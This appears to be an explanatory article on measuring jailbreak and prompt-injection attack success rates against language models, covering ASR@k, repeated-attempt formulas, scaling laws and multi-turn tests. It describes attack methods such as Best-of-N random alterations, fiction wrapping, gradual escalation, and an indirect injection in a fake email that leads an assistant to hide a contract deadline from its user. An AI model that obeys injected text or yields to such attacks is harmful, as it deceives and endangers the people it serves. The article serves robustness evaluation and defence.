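# Comparing adversarial robustness claims when the attacker's number of queries is fixed and disclosed

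## What an attack success rate is and where it is reported

An attack success rate (ASR) is how often an attacker who tries to make an AI model misbehave succeeds. Attacking a model to learn its weaknesses is called red teaming. Developers of large language models publish ASRs when they release a model, academic researchers use them to rank attack methods, and government institutes take their own measurements. Besides the model, the rate depends on what the attacker was trying to achieve, how many tries the attacker had, and who judged whether a try had worked, and published figures differ on all three.

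The target is the model under attack, and the attacker may be a person or a program, often a second language model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the fully automated setup as an attacker model, a target model and a judge. This setup needs only query access, meaning the ability to send a model text and read the response.

A goal is one harmful outcome the attacker wants, such as a forbidden answer or an unauthorised bank transfer. An attempt is one try at a goal, which some testers count as a single message and others as a whole conversation. The judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) represent the judge as a function that takes the original request and the model's response and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a human marker, a rule that searches for refusal phrases, or a language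 model with written marking instructions. All of these make mistakes, so Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from the one an ideal expert would give.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most published rates are for two families of attack, jailbreaking and prompt injection, which people mix up. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking.

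In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. The user words or disguises the request so that the model gives that help anyway. NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose of getting around the restrictions on a model's outputs.

Prompt injection is about whose instructions the model follows. A company that builds a chatbot usually puts a system prompt, its own standing instructions, ahead of whatever the customer types. In a direct prompt injection, the customer types something that overrides those instructions. The attacker is again the user, and the categories overlap because one message can both override the system prompt and extract forbidden help.

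In an indirect prompt injection, a third party who never talks to the model plants instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a file. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing chat and other systems. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text. The user is often the victim. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

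The difference matters when counting attempts. A jailbreaker can read the refusal and try again a few seconds later. Someone who plants text in a web page has to wait for an agent (a model that acts through tools such as email or a browser) to read it, and may never learn what the agent did. Tests tend to make the attack easier. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which participants saw the whole preceding conversation, knew the exact action they had to trigger and got immediate feedback. They describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

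### Counting goals and counting attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the "attack success rate" in most jailbreak studies is the share of goals that the attacker reached, so the name is misleading. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and their own introduction defines the rate as the share of attacks that succeed. Labels such as "Top-1" are also ambiguous. Depending on the paper, "Top-1" can mean that at least one try at a goal worked, or it can mean the score of the single best attack template.

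ASR@k, the attack success rate at k, removes the ambiguity. It is the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once within k attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

ASR@k = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ k]

Here n is the number of goals, qᵢ is the i-th goal, yᵢₜ is the target's response to it on attempt t, and J is the judge. The bracket is 1 if the judge rated any of the first k responses a successful attack, and 0 otherwise. A goal therefore adds the same amount to the total whether one attempt succeeded or three did.

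A small invented example makes the difference visible. An attacker pursues ten goals and makes three attempts at each.

| Goal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Successful attempts | Reached at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | success | success | 3 | yes |
| 2 | – | success | – | 1 | yes |
| 3 | – | – | – | 0 | no |
| 4 | success | – | success | 2 | yes |
| 5 | – | – | success | 1 | yes |
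| 6 | – | – | – | 0 | no |
| 7 | – | success | – | 1 | yes |
| 8 | – | – | – | 0 | no |
| 9 | success | – | – | 1 | yes |
| 10 | – | – | – | 0 | no |
| All | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 30 (30%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Nine of the thirty attempts succeeded, or 30%. Six of the ten goals were achieved at least once in three attempts, so ASR@3 is 60%. ASR@1 is 30% and ASR@2 is 50%. Three of the ten attempts succeeded in each round, so the target was no weaker in the third round than in the first. ASR@k rose only because goals 2, 5 and 7 were tried again. ASR@k can never fall as k grows, but the share of successful attempts can rise or fall.

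Neither ASR@3 nor the share of successful attempts can be calculated from the other. If the nine successes were all on three goals, ASR@3 would be 30%, and if they were on nine different goals, it would be 90%. The share of successful attempts is 30% in both cases.

The share of successful attempts also depends on when the attacker stops. If the attacker in the table stops trying each goal after the first success, as any sensible attacker would, they make 22 attempts, of which 6 succeed. The share drops to 27%, while ASR@3 stays at 60%.

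Papers use the same name for both kinds of figure. Dziemian and colleagues report an "ASR", calculated as successful attacks divided by total attempts, for each of 13 models, most of them current in late 2025. The rates range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.5% means that about one attempt in two hundred worked, in a competition where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. A reader used to the jailbreak literature could misread it as meaning that an attacker can achieve one goal in two hundred.

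*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in January 2025, reports success rates for the same attacks at k = 1 and k = 25. CAISI staff attacked an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when they tried each attack 25 times, with no change to the model.

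*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that ASR@k counts a success the same whether it took one query or the entire budget. Publishing ASR@k for every k up to the budget, not only for the full budget, would show how many queries the successes took.

### System cards and safety cases

Most of the attack success rates that matter outside academic work appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a model at release. The developer usually runs most of the tests. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it did the majority of the evaluations in-house, with some contributions from outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic issues a card with each release, covering the new model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decisions about how to deploy it.

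Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with protections that include real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. It considers the remaining risk low but not negligible. That judgement depends on how well the protections hold up against people trying to get past them, and attack success rates are a large part of the evidence for this.

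A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where an operator has to persuade a regulator before starting operations. For an AI system, the developer would normally write the safety case for whoever has to approve the deployment, either the company's own leadership or an outside authority. A system card can report an attack success rate as a finding on its own, but in a safety case the rate has to support a particular step in the argument, for example that an attacker with a given amount of time and access will probably fail. It cannot support that step unless the number of attempts is also reported.

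### Four claims that rest on success rates

People almost always publish an attack success rate to support a comparison: that model A is safer than model B, that a safeguard helps, that attack X is stronger than attack Y, or that a new release is safer than the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a careless comparison to a clinical trial that compares survival after two years on the new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. Papers on attacks fairly often make the equivalent mistake by giving one side more attempts than the other.

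Whether two models differ in measured robustness can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets per goal. If an attacker makes three attempts at each of ten goals, two models could each produce a forbidden answer on 9 of the 30 attempts, one of them every time on the same three goals and the other once each on nine goals. Both have a per-attempt success rate of 30%, but the attacker achieves three goals against the first model and nine against the second. The competition figures from Dziemian and colleagues can't show this kind of difference because they are also per-attempt rates. Dividing by attempts is a reasonable correction for uneven effort, since participants chose which models to attack. But the resulting ranking doesn't give the share of scenarios in which a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

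Claims about safeguards compare the same model with and without some protection. For example, Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 card that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, compared with API access without a system prompt. Such a protection may make each attempt less likely to succeed but still let a persistent attacker through, so its benefit would look large at one attempt and smaller at a hundred.

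Other safeguards limit the number of attempts. NIST lists bans on suspicious users and caps on total queries among the available defences. If a developer closes an account after its fifth suspicious request, the measure will have no effect in a test that allows exactly five attempts, but may have a large effect in one that allows fifty. So a tester who wants to credit such a safeguard has to report both how many attempts the test allowed and how many the attacker actually got.

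The problem is best documented for claims that one attack beats another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison on a Llama 2 chat model in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 responses per goal in which to find a success, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient had only one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient also took considerable computation, because it ran 500 optimisation steps before producing that response. But the two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them does not show which method is better.

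Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse. On the open model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than one that wraps the request in layers of fiction, when the rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses per goal and the fiction attack used one. When each could use at most five, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower. For the second comparison, the researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, and they say the experiment cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of changing the number of responses.

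The remaining claim, which developers make in nearly every card, is that the new release is safer than the old one. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matched or outperformed Opus 4.8 across its tests of agents, with the largest gains in resistance to prompt injection. It had made a similar claim for Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6, based in part on a new benchmark. The sentence summarizing the claim does not give the number of attempts in either card. If the older model faced ten attempts per goal and the newer one faced a hundred, a higher attack success rate for the newer model would not show that it is weaker. If the numbers were reversed, the newer model could look safer without any real improvement.

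Equal numbers of tries in the final test may not be enough for a fair comparison. CAISI found that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI staff then worked with red teamers from the UK institute to develop attacks for that version. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. CAISI measured the 81% on tasks it had held back during development, which is good practice, but the rate therefore does not count the tries the red teamers used to find those attacks.

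## How success grows with the number of attempts

Suppose an attacker has the same probability p of reaching a goal on every attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The attacker fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

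A low p gives less protection than it seems to. At p = 0.01, the attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. If better training cuts p to 0.001, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a large obstacle for a person typing each attempt but a rather small one if a script sends them.

ASR@k averages this probability over goals, and some goals are much harder than others. With G goals, and a probability pᵢ for the i-th:

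ASR@k = (1/G) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Averaging the pᵢ first and putting the result into the one-goal formula gives too high an answer for two or more attempts whenever the pᵢ differ. Over 100 attempts, raising a goal's p from 0 to 0.1 raises its chance of success from 0 to nearly 1, so raising p from 0.1 to 1 adds almost nothing. A few very easy goals therefore raise the average p without raising ASR@100 much.

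Differences between goals can also reverse a ranking of models. In an invented example, each attempt against Model X succeeds with probability p = 0.5 on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, while each attempt against Model Y succeeds with p = 0.02 on every goal.

| Attempts per goal | ASR, model X | ASR, model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| 25 | 10.0% | 39.7% |
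| 100 | 10.0% | 86.7% |

On a single attempt, X looks more than twice as vulnerable as Y. The order reverses at the sixth attempt, and by the hundredth the attacker has reached 10% of the goals on X and 86.7% on Y. Both measurements are correct, but the first applies to an attacker with one attempt and the second to an attacker with a hundred. A success-budget curve, which plots ASR@k for every k up to the budget, would show this reversal.

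Real test results show this kind of spread, including the rise from 57% to 80% that CAISI measured over 25 attempts. If p had been 0.57 for every task, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and the success rate after 25 attempts would have been 100%. So p must have been close to zero for some tasks, and repeated attempts helped the attacker little on those. The averages cover only five tasks, which is too few to estimate how common such tasks are.

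### The pattern in Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) gave the first description of how success grows over thousands of attempts. The attack sends a model randomly altered versions of a forbidden request until a response counts as harmful or the attack reaches N attempts. It doesn't use refusals to choose later attempts, which keeps it close to the conditions of the formula. The researchers ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with N up to 10,000.

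Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% within 100 attempts, at a cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000. Chance played a large part. When the researchers reused the exact texts that had worked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response only 46% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 15%.

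Across models the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −b. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left-hand side fell from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by about 1.9. For any single goal, the probability of continued failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across goals falls far more slowly, because the attacker succeeds on the easy goals early and the remaining ones are increasingly hard.

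Hughes and colleagues found that b was similar for many models while a varied widely. If b were the same for all models, their curves would never cross, and a ranking under this attack at 100 attempts would still hold at 10,000. However, later work with other attacks found much larger differences in slope.

They also used the law to predict the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For images and audio, they predicted the rate at 7,200 attempts, with average errors of 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest attack success rates, so a safety estimate based on them would understate the risk.

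### Estimating the curve from a log of attempts

No tester observes p directly. What a tester has is a log of n attempts at each goal, c of which succeeded. The simplest way to get ASR@k is to look only at the first k attempts, but that wastes the others and makes the answer depend on their order. A better estimate comes from asking how often an attacker would succeed with k attempts picked at random from the log. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) of those contain no success. The estimate for one goal is therefore

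1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the average over goals estimates ASR@k. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, credit the formula to a 2021 paper on code generation, where a success is a program that works.

In the previous section's invented table of ten goals with three attempts each, the first two columns gave an ASR@2 of 50%. The formula instead assigns 1 to each of the two goals with more than one success, 2/3 to each of the four goals with exactly one, and 0 to the other four. The average is 46.7%, and it doesn't depend on the order of the attempts.

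The counting formula needs at least k recorded attempts per goal, and the attacker has to continue after the first success, because otherwise c is never more than 1. Substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k avoids the first requirement but gives too low a result on average. With two successes in ten attempts, it gives 67% at k = 5, while the counting formula gives 78%. Both methods give zero for a goal with no recorded success, and the c/n estimate stays at zero however large k is.

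*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports ASR@k together with the expected number of queries to the first success. For a goal with c successes in n queries, this number is (n + 1)/(c + 1), so four successes in 100 queries give about 20. The paper reports the median over goals with at least one success. Because this median excludes the goals on which every query failed, it makes sense only alongside ASR@k.

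### What zero successes can prove

An attacker with probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 100 failures, the bound on p is just under 3%. By the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker with that p has a 95% chance of success in the next 100 attempts. So 100 failures on a goal don't rule out a likely success within the next 100 attempts. To exclude a success probability above 5% within k attempts, a tester needs about 58 × k failures in a row, which is roughly 5,800 for k = 100.

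A set of goals gives better evidence about the average. If a tester makes n attempts at each of G goals and never succeeds, the 95% upper bound becomes

ASR@k ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/(nG))

This holds even if the goals differ in difficulty, because the worst case for a given total number of failures is that all goals are equally hard. Fifty goals with 100 failures each rule out an ASR@100 above 5.8%. The same 5,000 failures rule out only an ASR@1,000 above 45%. If a developer reports "no successes" without n and G, readers cannot calculate either bound.

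Hughes and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none of the 159 requests when they sent each one once in plain wording. When they sent each request 500 times in the same wording, the success rate rose to about 7%.

### What a confidence interval has to resample

Testers often compute their intervals with a bootstrap, which recalculates the figure on many random resamples of the data and measures how much it varies. The interval depends on what they resample. Attempts at the same goal share that goal's difficulty, so 10,000 attempts at each of 159 goals give far less information than 1.59 million independent observations would.

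Hughes and colleagues resampled the attempts within each request but kept the 159 requests fixed, so their error bars reflect chance variation in the attempts but not in the choice of requests. If the 159 were a random sample from a wider class of harmful requests, that sampling alone could give the 41% success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a standard error of up to 3.9 points, and a 95% interval from about 33% to 49%.

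An interval meant to hold beyond the listed goals must come from resampling whole goals, each with all its attempts. Biroli (2026) does this in *Escaping Alignment* for the parameters of his model of repeated attacks. In a comparison of two models, each resample should use the same goals for both, because goals that are hard to achieve against one model tend to be hard against others. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. Resampling goals separately for each model would ignore this correlation and overstate the uncertainty in the difference.

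### Forecasting a large budget from a small one

Measuring ASR@1,000 directly takes 1,000 attempts per goal. Feng and colleagues propose SABER, a method that predicts it from about 100. The prediction depends on how p varies between goals, which SABER assumes follows a Beta distribution. This is a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, with two shape parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many goals have a p close to zero.

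The tester first makes n attempts at each of G goals and records the number of successes cᵢ for each. The next step is to find the α and β that make those counts most probable, by maximising

Σᵢ log B(cᵢ + α, n − cᵢ + β) − G × log B(α, β)

where B is the Beta function. This maximum-likelihood fit works with the raw counts. The cruder alternative, fitting a curve to the ratios cᵢ/n, would take zero successes in ten attempts as proof that p is exactly zero.

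Given α and β, the average of (1 − p)^N over all goals has an exact formula. For large N it simplifies to a power law, in which Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial:

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

So the share of goals the attacker has not yet achieved falls as N^(−α). When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals 1 − ASR, and Hughes and colleagues' formula becomes the same law with b = α. The two formulas differ at lower success rates.

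Feng and colleagues got their best results from an "anchored" version. The tester already has a measured ASR@n, and dividing the law at N by the law at n removes the constant in front:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose the attacker reached 40% of the goals in 100 attempts and the fit gives α = 0.3. At 1,000 attempts, the share of goals not yet reached is 0.6 × (100/1,000)^0.3 = 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30, so the forecast success rate is about 70%. This forecast is fairly sensitive to α. It would be 62% with α = 0.2 and 76% with α = 0.4.

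A larger α means faster growth from the same starting point. The paper mistakenly states at one point that risk amplifies rapidly when α is small. By its own formula, an attacker with a 40% success rate at 100 attempts needs about 6,300 attempts to reach 95% if α is 0.6, but almost 400,000 if α is 0.3.

The researchers tested the method on every combination of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automated judges. For each combination, they recorded 10,000 attempts per goal on the same 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes and colleagues had used, then forecast ASR@1,000 from random subsets of 100 attempts. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline that puts c/n into the one-goal formula. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the individual results average 1.66.) The error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts and 1.3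 with 200.

These results are good, but the baseline is weak because it treats every goal without a recorded success as unbreakable. Also, in six of the twelve combinations the true ASR@1,000 was above 97%, which left little room for forecasting error. In the other six, the mean error was 2.5 points for SABER and 17.3 for the baseline, so SABER's advantage is real, but the headline error slightly overstates its accuracy. The largest error was 6 points, on an attack that succeeded on 88.6% of goals, and SABER's forecasts were more often too low than too high.

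Feng and colleagues' confidence interval for the anchored forecast includes the uncertainty in α but treats the measured ASR@n as exact. ASR@n was measured on 159 goals, so it is also uncertain, and the interval is too narrow for any claim about harmful requests in general. Testing more goals helps more than making more attempts at each one, up to a point. With about 800 attempts in total, ten attempts at each of 80 goals gave an error of 2.98 points, compared with 3.46 for twenty attempts at each of 40 goals and 3.42 for five attempts at each of the 159.

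The experiments also include a real case like that of models X and Y, but with two attacks on one model instead of two models. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack model trained to write adversarial text had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but the random alterations of Hughes and colleagues had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the random alterations had succeeded on 92.6% of goals and the trained attacker on 75.2%. The fitted value of α was 0.37 for the random alterations and 0.16 for the trained attacker. The trained attacker almost always succeeded on some goals and almost never on others, so repeated attempts raised its success rate less.

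### Where the forecasts can fail

All these formulas assume independent attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that the counting formula always holds for the recorded attempts, but predicts an attacker's success only if the attempts are genuinely different from one another. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, sending that text repeatedly amounts to one attempt. An attacker who learns from refusals also breaks the assumption, but succeeds more often than the formulas predict because p rises over successive attempts.

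The forecasts also assume a fixed attacker and judge. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one set of goals under one combination of attack, model and judge, and are not constants of the model. For the random alterations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, α was 0.81 under one judge and 0.54 under the other. Across all twelve combinations it ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so the similar slopes that Hughes and colleagues saw under a single attack do not carry over to other attacks. Extrapolating from existing attacks, whatever the value of α, also cannot predict the success of a better attack, such as the one that red teamers developed with CAISI.

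The assumption about goals with p close to zero matters most for large budgets, because only these goals are left after many attempts. It is also the hardest to check. A goal with p = 0.0001 has a 99% chance of surviving 100 attempts, and if it survives, it can't be distinguished from an unbreakable one. At 10,000 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of reaching it. A forecast from 100 attempts therefore depends on an assumed shape for the distribution near zero, which can't be determined from the data.

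In Feng and colleagues' own checks, the Beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations. Where it failed, there tended to be too many goals at the extremes, where the attack nearly always or nearly never worked. A Beta distribution also rules out goals with p exactly zero, so plain SABER predicts that the attack eventually succeeds on every goal. For model X it would forecast slow growth past 10%, although the true curve is flat. The paper describes an extension in which a fraction π of the goals is unbreakable and ASR levels off at 1 − π, but a log of 100 attempts contains little information about π.

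Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work out how these near-zero goals determine the type of growth. They look at the probability that a response is safe, and at the highest value which that probability approaches for any request. Writing this value as e^(−μ), they show that for large k

1 − ASR@k ≈ constant × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

where ν is larger when requests close to the maximum are rarer. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero, the exponential factor disappears and the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of an unsafe response, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually takes over. Model Y is the pure exponential case, since every goal has the same 2% chance.

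In their experiments on open models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, success on plain requests followed the power law. Adding attack text from Greedy Coordinate Gradient or AutoDAN, another automated method, moved the curves towards exponential growth, and longer attack texts moved them further. On the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, even the safest requests then produced an unsafe response about one time in ten. At that rate, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 0.5% chance of failing every time. A tester who had fitted a power law to the plain requests would badly underestimate this attacker's chance of success.

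Halder and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training, and that stronger models still follow the power law even under attack. The evidence for the second claim is weak because it comes from a model they call "GPT-Turbo-4.5", which is not among the four commercial models the paper lists as tested.

Biroli disputes both laws. He attacked open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with up to 10,000 random alterations per request. The exponent of the supposed power law rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000, without ever settling. He argues that the distribution of p across requests is closer to log-normal, which has fewer values near zero than a Beta distribution and so makes the exponent drift upwards.

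Biroli attributes the switch to exponential growth to the size of the test set. Any finite set of breakable goals has a hardest one. Once the attacker has succeeded on all the others, the curve reflects only that goal, and the probability that it remains unbroken falls exponentially. When Biroli took random subsets of his 400 requests, each subset followed the slower law until its hardest request dominated the curve, and larger subsets switched later. This is strong evidence that his explanation holds for his own data. But his framework excludes attacks that optimise step by step, including Greedy Coordinate Gradient and AutoDAN, so it does not settle what happened in Halder and colleagues' experiments. A true minimum chance of failure and a single hardest goal produce the same curve, and only testing more goals can distinguish them.

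Biroli's model used results from 100 alterations to forecast the share of requests for which every attempt would still have failed after 10,000. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.2 on each of two Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. However, the fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 alterations, or 30,000 responses per request, which is more than the 10,000 attempts it was forecasting. His main automated judge was also poor, since human checkers agreed with only 14% of the responses it flagged on one model. The forecasts remained accurate with a stricter judge, under which no attempt succeeded for up to 43 of the 400 requests. For those requests, the data give only a lower limit on how many attempts an attacker would need.

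## What counts as one attempt

Biroli's 300 responses to each of 100 altered requests could count as 100 attempts or as 30,000. The choice matters because the formulas for repeated attempts assume that all attempts are of one kind and that none affects the next. Testers use the word "attempt" for at least five activities, and these assumptions hold for only some of them. A query is one response from the target, and an attempt can take more than one query.

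| What the attacker repeats | What the attacker learns between attempts | Which formula still applies |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | Nothing | 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p belongs to that prompt |
| Random variants of a prompt | Nothing | 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average over variants |
| Attacks from a stored pool | Nothing that changes the next attack | The counting formula, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), up to the size of the pool |
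| An attack revised after each reply | How the model or its defence reacted | Neither for single tries, both for whole searches |
| Turns in a conversation | Everything the model has said so far | Neither for single turns, both for whole conversations |

### Attempts that ignore earlier replies

An attacker who resends the same prompt relies on randomness in the model's output. Sending reworded variants adds a second source of chance, which can matter far more. Suppose a tenth of all variants of a request succeed half the time and the rest never do, so a random variant sent once succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who picks one variant and sends it 100 times has a 10% chance of success. Sending ten variants ten times each raises the chance to 65%, and sending 100 variants once each raises it to over 99%. All three attackers could truthfully report 100 attempts and the same success rate on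 a single attempt.

With a stored pool, the tester sends attacks written earlier. Each attack has its own chance of success on a given goal. After using them all, the tester can only resend them, so the counting formula applies only up to the size of the pool. Sending the historically strongest attacks first makes the curve rise faster but doesn't change its final height.

### Attempts that build on earlier replies

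If the attacker rewrites the attack after each reply, the probability of success changes along the way. Let pₜ be the probability that attempt t succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. The chance of success within k attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

This always holds, but it is little use for forecasting because the pₜ can rise, fall or jump. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes both a jump and a stall. Against the Data Sentinel defence, the attacker model's attacks all scored badly at first. It then found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a successful one. A curve fitted to the early attempts would have predicted almost no risk. Another of the paper's methods, an evolutionary search, could use 800 queries but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

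Drawing k attempts at random from such a log makes no sense, because the sixtieth attempt depends on the 59 before it. A tester can independently repeat only the whole search, starting from scratch. Nasr and colleagues ran the evolutionary search once per scenario. They report that results vary a lot between runs and expect several independent runs to do significantly better.

Conversations raise the same problem, because each reply depends on everything said before. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn dialogues, safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply. The opening turns often contain nothing harmful, so counting them as failed attempts would make the attack look weak. Ten separate opening turns are also not equivalent to one ten-turn conversation. Whole conversations can count as repeated attempts if each starts afresh. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang,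 Wei and colleagues, 2026) plots success against the number of full runs for two ways of generating prompts. The method taken from the Crescendo attack, which follows the same general plan every time and varies only through random sampling, reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The method taken from X-Teaming, which uses a different prepared plan in each run, improved more slowly and ended at about the same level.

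### Conversations and extra queries

A model that refuses a request once may comply after ten turns, either because the earlier turns made compliance more likely or because the attacker had ten chances. Distinguishing these explanations requires three measurements on the same goals with the same judge: a single prompt, ten prompts each sent in a fresh conversation, and one conversation of ten turns. The increase in success from one prompt to ten is the effect of extra queries, and any difference between the ten separate prompts and the ten-turn conversation is the effect of the conversation.

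Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco without the middle measurement. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each model, 30,090 in all, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. The table below gives the rates for seven of the models. Its last column uses 1 − (1 − p)^k to calculate k, the number of independent single prompts that would produce the multi-turn rate if each had the same chance p of success.

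| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Single prompts needed for the multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | about 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | about 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | about 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | about 5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | – |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | – |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | – |

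If all prompts were equally difficult, ten independent tries would be enough to produce GPT-5.4's ninefold rise, even if the earlier turns of a conversation had no effect. Prompts differ in difficulty, so the actual number would be higher. The report doesn't give the number of turns per conversation or a success rate for repeated single prompts, so readers can't tell how much of the rise the conversation caused.

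All three Amazon Nova models did much better in conversations than against single prompts. Extra queries can only raise the share of goals an attacker reaches, so the two tests must have differed in some other way too. The single prompts came from a bank of manipulation templates, such as impersonation and paraphrase, which Cisco's team had chosen partly for their high success rates. The conversations followed strategies such as role play and gradual escalation. The Nova models may be weak against the templates, or they may become more cautious as a conversation goes on, and the design cannot distinguish these explanations either.

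The multi-turn rate is also unusual in that it measures the share of attacks that succeeded, rather than the share of conversations. Each conversation averaged about 4.8 attacks, so the share of GPT-5.4 conversations with at least one success could be anything from about a quarter to nearly all, depending on how the successes were spread across conversations.

Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal. Their main practical conclusion, which does not depend on the cause, is that a buyer who ranks models by single-turn rates will get the wrong order for multi-turn conversations. Comparisons within the multi-turn test are more reliable. For example, turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5% under otherwise identical conditions.

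Older and smaller comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the conversation format. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks in both formats and found average success rates of 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations, but the effect of the format varied by model. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. Of those that succeeded against GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single prompt and none worked only as a conversation. This variation makes the Nova results less odd than they first appear.

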